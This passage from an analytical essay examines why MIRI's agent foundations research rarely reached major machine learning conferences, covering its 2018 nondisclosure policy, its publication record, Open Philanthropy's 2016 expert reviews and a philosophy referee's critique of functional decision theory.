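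Supervisors probably matter as much. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought a supervised graduate student would be substantially more productive than an unsupervised one. Few professors could supervise a thesis in agent foundations. When Critch listed good recent work, most of it came from MIRI and two university groups, led by Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Joseph Halpern at Cornell. Some of Halpern's papers concern "translucent" players, who believe others may notice if they change their strategy. Such players can have good reason to cooperate where betrayal is the rational choice in standard game theory. This theory is unusual, but a student can learn its methods from a game theory textbook and get help from a supervisor who uses them.

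Turner's paper on power-seeking is a similar case. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, was a reinforcement learning researcher who already knew the model. The paper took two years to reach NeurIPS, which was slow for machine learning but manageable within a PhD.

Foster and colleagues mention Andrew Wiles as someone who pursued a risky project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for a long time with little to show for it. Wiles was already a professor at Princeton, so he could wait for results. His problem was also more than three centuries old, and every mathematician would recognise a solution. A doctoral student in agent foundations usually has neither a secure post nor a problem whose solution would be so widely recognised.

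Job security alone does not seem to be enough. James Evans, one of Foster's co-authors, suggested that institutions could encourage riskier research by rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or by funding individuals regardless of the project they chose. MIRI came close to the Bell Labs arrangement by paying its researchers to work on problems it considered important, outside the university system of tenure and grants. Most of their work still never reached the main machine learning conferences. Doctoral students' lack of time can't be the reason, though it could help explain why so few people outside MIRI took up the same problems.

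## How much did MIRI's 2018 decision to stop publishing by default matter?

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of what its researchers discovered would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release it. The policy explains very little of why the main machine learning conferences publish so little formal theory of agency. Although Critch thought that about half the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, those conferences were publishing almost none of its work before 2018, and the policy never applied to anyone outside MIRI. It may have had a larger indirect effect on students and collaborators, who had less to read.

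### Deconfusion

MIRI's reasons depend on its idea of deconfusion, which Nate Soares, then its executive director, defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and why subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off. Adding eight items to an endless list then leaves its size unchanged, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no general meaning. Students now learn this quickly, though it took mathematicians centuries to work out.

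Soares believed that everyone, including himself, was still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a task. For example, a program that plays Go reasons about a board and not the world, which is one reason not to worry that it will take over. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world consists of. Ancient hunters could do it while believing that forests were full of spirits, so it can't depend on accurate physics.

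Soares also thought that small groups clear up these conceptual confusions, often one after another, because some questions make no sense until others have answers. In his view, concepts spread fast once they are coherent. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Most practical scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was at best in Faraday's position, so other people would lose little by waiting.

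The example supports patience better than it supports secrecy. As Soares says, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private until he could condense them himself, physicists might have waited much longer for the equations, because he didn't know enough mathematics. MIRI was betting that someone it already employed could put its ideas into mathematical form.

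### The five reasons

Three of MIRI's five reasons concern the time and effort it takes to explain its work. MIRI was in a hurry, because it expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe unless someone solved alignment first. It thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. It also thought researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write for a wide audience or defend their intuitions to it. MIRI could have acted on these three reasons by writing fewer papers, without keeping anything secret.

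The fourth reason was fear of helping people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1 lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety researcher could publish a discovery like it without worry. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that do. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI's work would turn out to be.

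The fifth reason, which followed from the fourth, was that MIRI's researchers were, according to Soares, shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. David Manheim, commenting on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing the threats they work on in case they give someone ideas. But the MIRI researchers already believed in the danger, and their reports of feeling freer don't show that they got better results.

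The second and fourth reasons are in tension. If an idea is too vague for a machine learning researcher to use, it is hard to see how it could speed up machine learning. MIRI answered that the danger might appear years later, after others had developed the idea. Soares accepted that this danger is smaller if deep learning is already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. AI has since advanced very quickly, almost entirely through deep learning, so by MIRI's own reasoning, publishing was probably less risky than it feared.

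### What the policy covered

MIRI was most secretive about a research programme it started in 2017. The aim was to build software, much of it in Haskell, for testing ideas about alignment. As part of the programme, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and control. It described these aims in general terms and withheld the technical details.

MIRI's researchers continued to publish on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, has no sharp boundary around it, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. In its review of 2018, MIRI called "Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, its biggest publication on agent foundations that year.

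But much of the theory was secret too. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes most of its research outside the 2017 programme as nondisclosed by default, and warns that the public part did not represent the whole.

The review of 2018 contains the most direct evidence that the decision reduced what outsiders could read. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas, and he later graded what it had published. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak-to-modest and 3 means modest.

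| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (trusting a successor or helper) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (parts that share the agent's goals) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made his predictions. Secrecy may therefore explain some of the shortfall, though slow progress could too. Most of the published work he graded was blog posts, which would have needed rewriting before any conference could consider them.

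Secrecy doesn't explain why Soares's paper on tiling agents is missing from MIRI's list. He had solved the original version of the problem while working on the new programme and decided to publish the solution. In the announcement he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and added that he wasn't spending much time on papers. MIRI still described it as forthcoming the following year.

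### Costs and reactions

MIRI expected the policy to be expensive. Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would have less to judge it by.
- Keeping secrets would bring social and practical burdens of its own.

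He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers. He wrote that the other drawbacks would probably be felt in full.

Axios covered the decision in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, which called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful at least as an experiment, since other groups could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

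People who followed MIRI's research were more divided. Among commenters on Bensinger's post, Ben Pace thought the policy sensible for a group concentrating on research but "a very bad strategy" for building a field. Donald Hobson worried that people who might join MIRI five years later would be less able to prepare by reading its current work. He suggested posting rough notes for them once someone had checked that the notes were safe. Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to duplicate results MIRI already had.

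Another comment, by John Maxwell, shows the kind of feedback MIRI stood to lose. He pointed out that machine learning researchers use "optimization" to mean finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used the word for that and also for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. Whether or not he was right, a group trying to clarify its concepts needs objections like this, and outsiders can't make them about work they haven't seen.

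Small donors also had too little published work to assess. One longstanding supporter, who reviewed AI safety charities every year, stopped giving in 2018 for this reason. He accepted that some research might have to be secret. But a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

MIRI's total funding doesn't show the feared damage. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. By late December 2020, it had raised about $6.4 million for that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Contributions from other donors fell from about $3.7 million to $2.0 million. This drop has more ordinary explanations than small donors losing confidence. In 2018 MIRI received a single gift of $1.02 million and raised $951,000 in its annual fundraiser, which together exceed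 the drop, and in 2020 it held no winter fundraiser.

Recruitment also held up reasonably well. MIRI wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, and several months after the announcement it still expected to add six to eight. These figures don't count people the policy may have deterred from applying.

### Papers before and after 2018

If the policy kept MIRI's work out, the conferences should have published more of it before 2018 than after. This is easy to check in MIRI's publication list, which generally files a paper under the year of its first version, even if a journal published it later.

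| Year | Papers and reports | With an outside venue | Main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| 2015 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 2016 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIRI's output began falling well before the 2018 announcement. The number of papers dropped every year from 2014 and was down to two by 2018. MIRI produced 52 papers in the five years to 2018 and six in the next five.

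The announcement may not be the right date to use, because MIRI started its new programme in early 2017 and had tried keeping research private before making this a general policy. The change of programme could therefore have caused the sharp falls in 2017 and 2018, by taking researchers away from writing papers or by making more of their results private. Using the earlier date does not change the conclusion about conferences. None of the 96 papers and reports that MIRI lists from 2001 to 2016 appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Its only main-track paper, by Armstrong and Mindermann, came out at NeurIPS in December 2018, about two weeks after the announcement.

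The absence of main-track papers after 2018 is also unsurprising. Before then, one of 52 papers had reached a main track. At that rate, the chance that none of the next six would reach one is about 89%.

If MIRI had kept writing 12 papers a year, as in 2016, it would have produced 60 in five years, and at the old rate about one of them would have reached a conference's main track. The policy could have prevented many more conference papers only if MIRI would otherwise have changed its submission habits. For example, if it had submitted all 60 and reviewers had accepted a quarter, the conferences would have published 15. Nothing in Soares's account suggests that MIRI was about to start submitting more, since he thought AI had no venue for the kind of result he cared about.

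The policy didn't stop MIRI's older work from being published. After the announcement, Critch's paper on Löb's theorem and "Cheating Death in Damascus" both appeared in journals, and a revised paper by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on estimating the answers to hard computational problems appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. All three papers dated from 2016 or 2017, and their authors chose logic and philosophy journals over machine learning conferences.

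Another way to test how much the policy mattered is to look at people it did not bind. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate who was free to publish and made most of her work public. She shared many of MIRI's interests, but the only paper of hers that MIRI lists from after 2018 went to an ICLR workshop, not the main track.

Researchers with no obligation to MIRI were also free to publish, and some did publish theory of agency, including Abel and colleagues on rewards and Richens and colleagues on world models. Most of the main-track agency papers described earlier appeared after 2018, so the conferences may have published more of this theory after MIRI's decision than before it. It remained rare, though, and MIRI's secrecy can't explain why thousands of academics who had never worked there wrote so little on the subject.

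The decision could still have influenced researchers outside MIRI. With less of MIRI's work to read, they had fewer open problems to take up, and students had less reason to think the subject was making progress. Turner feared duplicating hidden results but went ahead, and his paper on power-seeking appeared at NeurIPS three years later. His case is mildly reassuring, but the publication record would not show anyone who gave up for the same reason.

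### What became of the research

In late 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its 2017 programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

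This is weak evidence against the claim that secrecy would speed up research. The project was ambitious enough that it might well have failed even if the work had been public. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, or taken up the researchers' time without finding one.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority, in place of research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. At the end of June 2024, its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI said this was because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. It had considered keeping the team as a separate group that was still legally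 part of MIRI, with its own restricted funding, but decided against it.

Researchers who left MIRI were no longer bound by its policy of not publishing by default, but they may not have had time to write conference papers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described being out of a job for over a month. The decision to close the team, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. The seven papers that MIRI lists for 2024 and 2025 are about AI policy and related questions, and none is about the theory of agency.

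No paper on the list since 2018 presents the new foundations for optimisation that MIRI was looking for in 2017. MIRI did release some of its other research. In 2020 Garrabrant published a series of posts on "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. A frame lists the ways the agent could be, the ways the environment could be, and the world that results from each combination. Researchers can divide the same world into agent and environment in several ways and study how the divisions relate. That year Kosoy and Appel also introduced "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be at least slightly wrong.

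MIRI considered these two frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. Since both were public, secrecy was no longer an obstacle to conference publication. Cartesian frames began as a series of posts and became a preprint in 2021, but MIRI lists no conference or journal for it. Garrabrant's next framework, "finite factored sets", which is meant to infer the order of events from the logical structure of what one knows, also appeared as a preprint that year. To get this work into a conference's main track, someone would still have had to turn it into nine pages that a machine learning reviewer could follow.

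Nobody outside MIRI can say how much the unreleased work was worth. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the software project, so it may not have produced many publishable results, and much of it wasn't formal agency theory. They gave no similar assessment of the theory they withheld between 2018 and 2024. The published theory isn't a reliable sample of what they withheld, since MIRI called the published work unrepresentative.

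Even a failed project could have been useful to other researchers. If the theory behind the software was wrong, a paper explaining why might have saved someone else from trying it. If MIRI implemented the theory badly, someone else might want to try again. Soares could not tell which had happened, and outsiders have much less information. When the agent foundations team left in 2024, the first reader to comment on MIRI's announcement asked for a postmortem of the team's work.

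## What did experts say when they judged the work on its merits?

Two years before MIRI announced its policy, outsiders examined its theory more closely than a conference would have. The foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years and wanted to know whether the research was good. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy recent work, and MIRI named five papers or results, all in agent foundations:

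- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Kumar, on a theorem prover that reasons about itself.
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy.
- "Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant and three colleagues, on probabilities for mathematical statements.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, on learning from results that arrive late.
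- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one outside reviewer with the right background for the theorem-proving paper. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at the time, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's work on AI risk, heard the result and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

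The experts found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The theorem-proving paper was a notable exception, and Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. The output as a whole seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research the foundation could support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative.

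The foundation gave $500,000, a third of the annual sum it had considered. It still made a grant because it wasn't sure of its own verdict, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and hoped the money would bring more technical people into the field. It doubted its verdict partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

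The comparison with a graduate student counts against the work more for a funder, who could pay for a student instead, than for a conference, which accepts many papers by graduate students.

### The objections

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The reviewers raised objections about correctness, difficulty, motivation and relevance to real AI systems.

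The experts judged the theorem-proving paper most favorably. Suppose a program may replace itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will follow the same rule, so the old one has to rely on proofs that its successor will find later. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for such proofs can't prove its own consistency, which seems to rule this out. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution uses a series of logical systems, each of which assumes one more enormous infinite set than the system before it. The extra assumption is enough to show that whatever the previous system proves is true. In principle, a program that starts *n* systems above the first can approve a chain of *n* successors.

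The outside reviewer believed this was the first system to support such a ladder of any height in a general-purpose theorem prover, and called it an "important milestone". The reviewer also acknowledged the project's difficulty, estimating that about 20 people could start one like it. The main complaint was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

The objections about correctness all concern the paper on delays. In it, a learner predicts the results of computations, which may take any length of time to arrive, and can consult a set of rival forecasters. The paper shows that no method can always keep up with the best forecaster. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a method can approach the best possible predictions if one of the forecasters already makes them. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of this second result,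 including a step that treats a random quantity as fixed. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, but couldn't confirm the theorem as written. The other outside reviewer complained of "a lot of hand-waving".

This paper also did worst on difficulty. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. An adviser said the theorem seemed easy because the paper assumes that one of the available forecasters is exactly right. Delays mean that the learner sees an unrepresentative sample of results, which is dangerous when every forecaster is slightly wrong, but a forecaster that is exactly right is right on any sample.

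The outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" mainly questioned its motivation. The paper describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it computes. For example, if each statement in a sequence implies the next, the probabilities along the sequence must converge to a limit. The first reviewer believed the theorems but didn't see why properties like this were the right ones. A decision maker has to act on the current probability, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could determine how far it was from its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved something similar about logical induction. The second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms didn't.

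The first reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer gave five specific objections and was enthusiastic about the general area, so this seems to be more than a complaint about outsiders. A reviewer of the paper on delays made a similar point about motivation. The problem exists only because computing power is scarce, so it seemed almost self-defeating to the reviewer to solve it with a method that assumes unlimited computing power.

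The advisers were mostly concerned with relevance. One doubted that the logical obstacle in the theorem-proving paper would ever arise, because future AI systems would probably use logic as one tool among many rather than work by proving theorems. Another disagreed that better reasoning in the limit makes a system safer. A system that misses some patterns can be perfectly safe if it knows how unsure it is, while one that satisfies inductive coherence can be certain of something false today, provided it would correct itself with more computing time. This adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, in which researchers identified and removed a specific bias in a real system, a popular reinforcement learning method that systematically overestimates how good its situation is.

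Nearly all the objections in the nine reviews are about the substance of the work, and MIRI could answer them with a better proof, example or argument. No reviewer complained that a paper lacked a benchmark score.

### What MIRI predicted and how it replied

MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without a lot of discussion, whether or not MIRI had made progress. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) gives the forecasts Soares made before the reviews came in.

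| Paper | Forecast chance that outsiders would call it good | What outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | Easy, with gaps in the proof |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | Difficult and important |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | Reasonable but not very interesting |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | Very mixed |

If good work of this kind seldom impresses outsiders, an unenthusiastic review is weak evidence against it. Suppose a valuable paper impresses an outside reviewer 20% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. Someone who initially gives a paper a 50% chance of being valuable should lower that only to 46% after one unimpressed reviewer, and to 41% after two.

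The forecasts don't fully support this defence. Soares gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of a good reception, but its outside reviewer praised it highly. So at least one expert could see the merit of difficult work by MIRI without much discussion. Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about delays incorrect. A gap in a proof counts against a paper even if the reviewer doesn't know why the problem matters.

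MIRI had probably already submitted at least one paper like "Inductive Coherence" to a large AI conference. In his forecast, Soares expected the paper's reviews to resemble "the IJCAI reviews", a reference to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and he had forwarded some earlier peer reviews to Open Philanthropy. He predicted that reviewers would find the paper well written and correct, but wouldn't know whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it addressed or how anyone could apply it.

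Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. Soares also agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review of the same paper. He thought neither that paper nor "Inductive Coherence" was compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in π. MIRI found it interesting that the simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and its attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

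Soares had a good answer on one technical point. A reviewer had asked why the paper on delays ignored the simplest standard method, which gives each rival forecaster a weight and raises the weights of those with good records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make this method fail. Suppose results come in batches of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single coin toss determines every result in a batch, and the learner sees none of them until the batch is over. After a batch of 1,000 heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the standard method relies on it for the next batch. But a new toss determines that batch, so the best forecast is 50%.

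Soares also argued that the algorithms, though absurdly slow, improved on earlier ideals of reasoning, such as Solomonoff's, which no computer can run. He didn't expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems either, but he argued that real systems will use shortcuts, and that a shortcut is unlikely to work well if it approximates a method that fails. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable systems without understanding how they reason. He also thought basic research was more likely than the advisers believed to change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

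### Was it a fair hearing?

Soares later argued online that the selection of papers had been unfortunate. MIRI had presented the conflict between "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays as a single result, but the reviewers assessed the two papers separately. He might have replaced them with Critch's paper on Löb's theorem and the paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on players who learn about each other if he had wanted to impress people with technical difficulty. MIRI did submit the second of these, which UAI published, and Soares thought it had at least a 40% chance of a good reception. Open Philanthropy didn't review it because the foundation wanted work by newer staff, to learn what another hire would add, and preferred to avoid older work that might have involved Christiano.

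A critic in the same forum discussion disagreed, and argued that MIRI had known people doubted the technical quality of its work, so it should have sent its best papers by academic standards. The critic also struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, or one more favourable to MIRI, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had put in his 100 hours, and outside experts had read the papers. If even these people had failed to understand the work, the critic wrote, MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

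The critic is right that the review took far more effort than a NeurIPS paper receives, but goodwill and effort don't make up for a poor sample. Although MIRI had few papers to choose from, the two Soares would have preferred later appeared in peer-reviewed venues. The review is better evidence about the papers the experts read than about MIRI's theory as a whole.

Open Philanthropy's review also differed from a conference review. The reviewers knew that MIRI had written the papers, while NeurIPS hides authors' names. MIRI drafted its written replies after the foundation had made its decision, while NeurIPS authors reply before the decision. Most importantly, a funder has to judge what more money would achieve, while a conference judges only the finished paper. Open Philanthropy put the funding question mainly to its advisers and asked the outside reviewers about argument, novelty, difficulty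 and significance. Those criteria are close to the ones NeurIPS uses, so the outside reviews are the better guide to what a conference would have done. Based on them, NeurIPS would probably have rejected the paper on delays because its proof was incomplete and it overlooked relevant work. "Inductive Coherence" might have had a chance with more sympathetic reviewers.

### The outside review of logical induction

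A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, 2.5 times the first grant. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

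This is the best evidence that a first-rate machine learning researcher could admire agent foundations. It also fits MIRI's complaint about the selection, since no outsider had assessed logical induction in 2016. But it is one favourable opinion, and the advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable. Open Philanthropy had become more convinced of a weaker claim, that MIRI's work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable because it was so unlike other AI safety research. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made several other grants in the area.

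A conference might have treated logical induction much as the foundation did. One reviewer might have given it an excellent score while others doubted its significance, and the area chair would have had to decide whether that reviewer had seen something the others missed.

### A referee in philosophy

In 2017 Dewey considered whether social causes could explain why so few AI researchers supported MIRI's theory. He thought they explained some of it, since MIRI was outside the university system and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions accurately, and academics had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as AI systems that accept correction. He was fairly sure, however, that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance, and he blamed philosophers' lack of interest in it on social dynamics and poor communication.

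Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed some of that work, gave a different explanation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes reviewing a paper on the subject by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. Under causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, an agent should consider what each act would cause. Under functional decision theory, the agent should consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer. The difference matters when other people can predict the procedure's answer.

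Schwarz objects to functional decision theory with a case in which a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1. Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay, because the threat has already been made and $1 is a small price. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse. Schwarz finds refusing insane, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. In the comments, a defender of the theory argues that a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who would refuse, so refusing could never lead to ruin. Schwarz replies that he meant a predictor who is occasionally wrong.

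Schwarz objected to publication because he thought the paper met only one of four ordinary standards, which was that it made a significant point. He thought it was unclear, was wrong about its place in the existing literature, and lacked coherent arguments for its claims. He says that being unconvinced was not his reason for objecting, since published papers rarely convince him either.

His most serious technical complaint was that the theory requires the agent to reason from impossible suppositions. A decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it answers "refuse", then supposing that it answers "pay" is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption like this, so the agent could conclude both that paying leads to ruin and that it doesn't. The theory therefore needs special rules for reasoning about such cases, which Yudkowsky and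 Soares had acknowledged they didn't have. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that developing them would first require a theory of logical uncertainty, which is one reason MIRI cared about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

Schwarz also objected that the paper ignored similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier and misdescribed the rival theories. He said it claimed that functional agents "outperform" others but gave no neutral way to measure performance. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz said that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and that this paper failed mainly because it wasn't clear or accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders.

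Other people disputed some of Schwarz's criticisms. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls several of them unfair or wrong.

 

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is largely negative about the theory but clearly respectful of its developers. It says that many people in the online rationality community take the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists do not.

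Even so, a leading journal later published a paper on the same theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) offered new counterexamples to the two main rival theories and presented functional decision theory as a solution to both sets of problems. The theory was as radical as before, and Soares was still at MIRI. The papers differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but its publication supports Schwarz's claim that philosophy journals would publish the idea if someone presented it well enough.

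### Neither mathematics nor science

The objections of 2016 came up again in a long online argument in August 2025. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain why outsiders find the subject hard to place. Researchers in the field want to understand something in the real world, as scientists do, but they work almost entirely by mathematics and philosophy. Altair reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair doesn't think current models display the phenomenon these researchers study. The model for this kind of research is the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before anyone had built a modern computer.

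The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that researchers need experiments to find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. The commenter considered elegance a poor guide because people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can study two kinds of partly agent-like system, humans and current AI models, and saw no reason to trust a theory about the first very powerful AI if it explains nothing about either.

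Another commenter, aysja, answered that abstract thought had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Turing machines and information theory. Aysja added that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few great successes can justify a method that usually fails. The anonymous critic replied that physicists had eventually tested their thought experiments and thrown out the ones that failed.

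Two commenters disputed Altair's claim that Alan Turing developed his theory in order to build better computers. They pointed out that Turing had been trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and that the practical work came later. This weakens Altair's analogy, because mathematicians could recognise Turing's answer to Hilbert's question without knowing whether it would ever be useful. Agent foundations has few questions whose answers can be recognised that way.

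The two sides were closer than they first appeared. Altair explained that the work avoided experiments but still aimed for a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, that theory did not yet exist, so there was nothing to test. That is a reasonable position for a researcher, but it leaves a conference with nothing to review. A NeurIPS Theory paper needs a result or a rigorous framework, and someone still looking for the right definitions has neither.

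### Relevance in the age of neural networks

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are trained neural networks and are improving quickly, so that condition looks much more likely to be met. In his reply, Soares hoped that basic research might shift the field towards systems that are easier to understand, as it had once shifted from hand-written rules to deep learning, but no such shift has happened.

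There is a case for the advisers' view that the theory is useless for neural networks, though they could still be wrong. Researchers in agent foundations often describe an agent as a set of beliefs and a separate rule for making decisions. In a language model, a single network does both jobs, and nobody knows how to isolate the decision rule and examine it. Engineers may therefore learn little about a language model from a theorem about ideal decision rules.

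The relevance objection counts against particular papers, not against formal agency theory in general. It is strongest against work such as the theorem-proving paper, which is most useful if people can prove things about the AI systems they build. It is weakest against theorems that assume nothing about how an agent works inside, such as the result by Richens and colleagues on world models.

Some of MIRI's other questions may have become more relevant. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* argues that it is increasingly inaccurate to treat a language model as separate from its environment. As these systems gain tools and influence, their actions change the world that supplies their later training data. A model is also much smaller than the world it has to predict, which is a central difficulty in MIRI's work on embedded agency. But even if these questions apply to language models, the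 theory may not help anyone answer them.

A little evidence suggests that such ideas can also yield predictions. In the discussion of Altair's post, Cole Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would forecast sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal distribution reasonably well without extra training. An experiment apparently confirmed this. Wyeth called the connection "very loose" and was working on a better example. Such a prediction is a direct answer to the anonymous critic, because the experiment could have contradicted it.

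## Does the work appear when a venue changes its rules?

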